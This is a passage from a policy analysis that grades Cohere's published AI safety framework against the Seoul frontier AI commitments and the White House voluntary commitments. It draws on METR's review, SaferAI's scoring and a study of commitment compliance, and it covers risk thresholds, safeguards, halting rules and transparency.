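METR similarly observes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular domains "rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risk". A framework can cover everyday harms as well as severe ones and still satisfy the pledge. But only about one of the 19 pages in Cohere's framework is about catastrophic risks, and most of that page explains why Cohere concentrates on other risks.

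### Paragraph I: assessing risks

Under paragraph I, a risk assessment should consider what a model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. Cohere does well on the second. It rates harms in specific business settings, lists risks for four stages of a model's life, and tests each model before launch.

The framework does less well on capabilities. It includes no test of whether a model could help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Cohere also does not assess what the public might do with downloaded weights, although misuse is easy to foresee when anyone can download them.

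The signatories also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Cohere has independent firms test its security before significant releases. Its red teaming "may include" outside bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems. This wording commits Cohere to very little, but the pledge is almost as loose, so this is not a reason to mark Cohere down.

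### Paragraph II: thresholds for intolerable risk

Under Paragraph II, a signatory must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It must check whether a model has crossed them and how close it is to doing so. It should seek advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, and make them consistent with international agreements. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

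Cohere's no-regression rule, under which a new model must not be significantly worse than earlier ones, is the only part of its framework that resembles a threshold. Whether Cohere has met any of paragraph II depends mainly on whether this rule counts as one.

There is a reasonable case that Cohere's release rule sets a threshold for intolerable risk, as the pledge requires. Signatories may base thresholds on capabilities, safeguards, "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors". The rule limits how often a model gives harmful answers, which reflects how well its safeguards work, so it is the right kind of measure. Cohere calls the rule its bright line for deciding when a model is "acceptable" from a risk management perspective, and an unacceptable risk is much the same as an intolerable one. Cohere also offers to help customers meet "additional thresholds", which suggests that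 it regards its own release test as a threshold.

Some other companies' thresholds are similar to Cohere's. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, yet one of xAI's limits is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how the model behaves more than what it is able to do. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which requires comparing the model with other tools. Cohere's rule therefore should not fail merely because it measures behaviour or compares one model with another.

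But xAI sets a fixed numerical limit on a severe risk, while Cohere's rule has no fixed number and does not concern a severe risk. None of Cohere's published safety tests covers biological weapons or cyberattacks. The pledge ties thresholds to severe risks, and Cohere cannot use its rule to tell when those risks have become intolerable, because the rule does not involve measuring them.

The rule sets no minimum score even for child sexual exploitation, which Cohere considers very severe and does test for. The limit depends on what Cohere released before, and Cohere has not said how many unsafe answers would be too many.

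The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders can compare two of Cohere's open models, but they don't know how large a decline Cohere would consider significant.

Cohere could turn its present rule into a real threshold without changing much. It would have to add tests for severe risks, choose one model as a permanent baseline and explain why that model's level of risk is tolerable. For example, "No future model may give a novice more help with a biological weapon than Command A does" would be a threshold, even though it compares two models.

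Cohere also does little to meet the other parts of paragraph II. It explains why it takes a different approach from companies with catastrophic thresholds, but not why the risk its rule permits is tolerable. It rates four specific examples of harm, but doesn't call any of them intolerable. It rates discriminatory résumé summaries as High for both likelihood and severity, yet treats summarising résumés as a normal use of its models. Presumably it expects safeguards to reduce the risk, but it doesn't say how far.

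Two non-profit organisations reviewed the framework, but Cohere does not mention consulting the Canadian government or considering international agreements. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, to which Canada belongs, would have been a natural place to start.

Paragraph II is therefore "not met". Someone who counts child abuse material as a severe risk and accepts a moving baseline as a threshold could fairly say that Cohere has met a small part of it, but the framework still lacks the explanation and examples that the paragraph calls for.

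### A middle course

Cohere had options between setting a precise threshold and setting none. Other companies have found ways to deal with risks they could not yet measure well.

OpenAI, as quoted by METR, lists "Research Categories" that include nuclear and radiological threats and models that copy themselves. OpenAI sets no thresholds for these risks, in some cases because it needs more research to measure them rigorously, but it says that work on them is required now. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy treated cyberattacks similarly. Anthropic did not yet know where to set the threshold, so it promised to keep assessing the risk and to test its models before or after deployment.

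If Cohere had promised to do the same for biological weapons and cyberattacks, it could have kept its objection to the research and still partly met paragraph II. Instead, it writes that "more work is needed" on ways to assess such threats, but doesn't commit to doing any of it.

### The clause on evolving science

Cohere could also defend itself without calling its release rule a threshold. The signatories grouped the eight paragraphs under three outcomes: managing risks effectively, being accountable and being transparent. Because the science is still developing, they allowed changes to their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to these outcomes, as long as they publicly explained why. Cohere could say that it pursued the first outcome, found the research on thresholds too immature and published its reasons.

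This defence fits what Cohere wrote, but the clause concerns approaches that "may evolve in the future". Cohere left catastrophic thresholds out of its first framework, less than nine months after it signed. It also never told readers that it was departing from the pledge, so they would have to compare the two texts to find out.

If a page of reasons is enough to excuse a signatory from paragraph II, a company could also excuse itself from the rest of the pledge by writing a page on each of the other seven paragraphs. Still, Cohere deserves some credit for disagreeing openly, because a company that published vague thresholds and ignored them would appear more compliant and be harder to criticise.

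### Paragraph III: safeguards

The signatories agreed to explain how they would choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within their thresholds. Their two examples were changing how a system behaves and strong security for unreleased weights. Cohere covers the first with its filters and Safety Modes and the second with its limits on staff access.

Without thresholds, though, nobody can tell whether these safeguards are strong enough, or when Cohere would have to strengthen them. By contrast, the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, aims to make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious individual or organisation, including one backed by a state, could obtain the weights (quoted by Stelling and colleagues). An auditor could test G42's security against that aim. Cohere does not say which attackers its controls should keep out, so its list of measures only partly meets paragraph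 III.

### Paragraph IV: when a model is too dangerous

A signatory also needs an explicit process for a model that reaches or crosses a threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the signatory has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Cohere says it investigates and mitigates any regression before deployment. Together with the no-regression rule, this implies that it will not launch a significantly worse model until it has fixed the problem. But paragraph IV is mainly about problems that a company cannot fix, and Cohere doesn't say what it would do if it faced one. It also doesn't mention stopping development.

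Suppose Cohere's staff find, late in training, that a new model can break into a typical hospital's network without human help. Under the framework, they would probably classify this as a risk of malicious use. They might rate its likelihood as Low in a business setting, because employers control what their staff do. The final evaluation would not count the new skill as a regression, since no earlier model had it.

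The chief scientist, who has the final say, could still refuse to release the model. This is a real safeguard, and a cautious chief scientist might well use it. But the public would be relying on one person's judgement, because the framework doesn't require the chief scientist to refuse. It also doesn't require Cohere to pause training, protect the weights more strictly or tell a government what it has found.

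Other companies have such rules. METR reports that Meta, for instance, has committed to stop development if a model reaches its "critical" threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. METR checked whether each company had set conditions for halting deployment and, separately, for halting development. Of the twelve companies, only Cohere had neither. Naver and Nvidia each had one of the two, although METR did not count either as having capability thresholds. Cohere could therefore have promised to hold back a dangerous model without first settling its doubts about thresholds.

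The rest of the industry is not very strong here either. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 0% for its policy on halting development, but the best four companies got only 50%. In February 2026 one of those four, Anthropic, removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it published extensive reasons. Paragraph IV is evidently a hard promise to keep when competitors may carry on. That could excuse a cautious or conditional rule, but Cohere wrote no rule at all, so the verdict is "not met".

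### Paragraphs V to VIII: improvement, accountability and openness

Paragraph V requires companies to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and check their safeguards, and to contribute to good practice and science. Cohere has a good record of contributing. It was a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and works with OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks. When it published the framework, its research lab supported a community of more than 3,000 researchers and gave some of them subsidised access to its models. But most of the standards work Cohere describes concerns ordinary security, and the company doesn't commit to improving the research on catastrophic risks that it criticises.

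Paragraph VI concerns accountability within the company. Cohere makes the chief scientist responsible for releases, but the signatories also agreed to assign enough resources and to keep reviewing their internal governance. Cohere mentions no safety budget or staffing level, no oversight by its board and no way for employees to report that the company has broken its own rules.

For paragraph VII, Cohere promises to publish documentation on its models' abilities, limitations and test results. Stelling and colleagues gave it 43% for transparency about evaluations, the same as Google DeepMind. They graded only what companies say in their frameworks, which companies do not always follow. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. The main documents for Cohere's Command A+ similarly contain no safety test results, and a grade that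 counted this would probably be lower.

Paragraph VIII is the easiest to meet. A signatory only has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its models' risks, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows the framework. A company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. Cohere describes outside testers who assess its models' risks, and it thanks two organisations for reviewing the framework. It does not say whether outsiders check that it follows the framework, but if none do, one sentence saying so would be enough.

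### SaferAI's score of 8%

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 criteria, giving 0% for no mention of a criterion, 10% for barely acknowledging it, and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the results.

| Dimension | Cohere | Median | Highest score |
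|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 12% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

The four dimensions have equal weight, so Cohere's overall score is (7 + 5 + 12 + 7) ÷ 4 = 7.75%, which rounds to 8%.

Cohere did best at deciding which harms to prioritize. It got 75%, the highest mark of any company, because it explains that it ranks harms by likelihood and severity and gives examples of its ratings. But this criterion makes up only 0.6% of the total weight, so it added less than half a percentage point to Cohere's overall score. Cohere also tied with Meta for the top mark, 50%, on looking for new risks after deployment, though Cohere mostly looks for security flaws.

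Cohere's worst results are for monitoring dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release a model. It got 0% for monitoring capabilities, the lowest score of the twelve companies. It does not explain how it would draw out everything a model can do, how often it would repeat its tests, or how it would allow for later improvements such as fine-tuning. It got 10% for its release procedure, while ten of the companies got at least 50%. The researchers treated the no-regression rule as a statement of how much risk Cohere will accept, which supports the argument that the rule is a kind of threshold. They also gave it 10% on that criterion, because it is vague and leaves Cohere a lot of discretion.

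Under the study's weights, Cohere's overall score would have risen by an estimated 3.2 points if it had matched Anthropic's 64% for monitoring capabilities. A halting policy as good as the best four would have added 1.6 points. Both changes together would have brought Cohere to about 12.6%, ahead of Naver (10%) and Magic (11%), a company that develops AI for coding.

Cohere's 8% is its score against what Stelling and colleagues call an aspirational benchmark, not the share of its pledge that it kept. The criteria include an internal audit function and a numerical limit on risk, neither of which the signatories promised in Seoul. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would still have scored only 54%. Cohere's rank is therefore more informative than its percentage, although the gap between Cohere and Naver is small enough to depend on a few judgement calls.

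The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third with 24%. This is a conflict of interest, but without G42, Cohere would still be last and the median would still be 18%.

The study's detailed reasons contain at least one mistake. Its evidence for how Cohere monitors its safeguards includes a sentence about studying models in use that does not appear in Cohere's framework. Cohere's actual statements support some credit for monitoring, and a zero would have lowered its overall score by only half a point. The study is also slightly unfair when it says that Cohere explicitly does not consider potential future risks. Cohere calls them important to consider but bases its tests and release decisions on other risks.

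### The White House commitments

Cohere had made similar promises before Seoul, when it signed voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. Cohere met 13, or 43%, compared with an average of 53%.

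These results are relevant to the Seoul pledge because its signatories also affirmed eight current best practices, which match the White House commitments almost item by item.

| Commitment | Indicators Cohere met |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | 1 of 3 |
| Sharing information | 1 of 4 |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 0 of 2 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 |
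| Public reporting | 5 of 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 |

The perfect score for marking audio and images means little, because Wang and colleagues automatically gave these points to companies whose models produced neither, which probably included Cohere. Without those points, Cohere met 9 of 26 indicators, or 35%.

Cohere also missed the indicator for reporting on adversarial testing, even though it had published results from the BOLD bias benchmark. BOLD uses ordinary prompts, so good results on it are little evidence of how a model responds to someone trying to misuse it.

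The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, six weeks before Cohere published its framework. The framework fills some of the gaps they found, since Cohere describes its own red teaming, limits on access to unreleased weights and a bug bounty. If each of these had earned a point, Cohere would have met 16 indicators, or 53%, the same as the average. These three additions, all in testing and security, are the best evidence that the framework improved Cohere's public record.

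### Why a published framework can still get low marks

Stelling and colleagues describe the twelve companies in their study as those that "fulfilled their commitments" to publish a framework, and then give Cohere the lowest score. These judgements are consistent because the first is about whether a company published a framework, which Cohere did, and the score is for what the framework contains.

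METR also counts Cohere among the companies with a published policy, though it finds fewer of the common elements in Cohere's policy than in any other. METR is right to include Cohere, which has published a detailed document that the public can examine and criticise. Leaving it out would group it with Mistral AI and others that had published nothing.

Governments and customers may check only whether a company published a framework. A signatory could then get most of the public credit for the pledge with a document that omits thresholds and a halting rule, the parts most likely to cost it money. Cohere cited its Seoul signature and the framework in its announcement about the EU's code of practice, but did not mention that the framework has no thresholds for severe risks.
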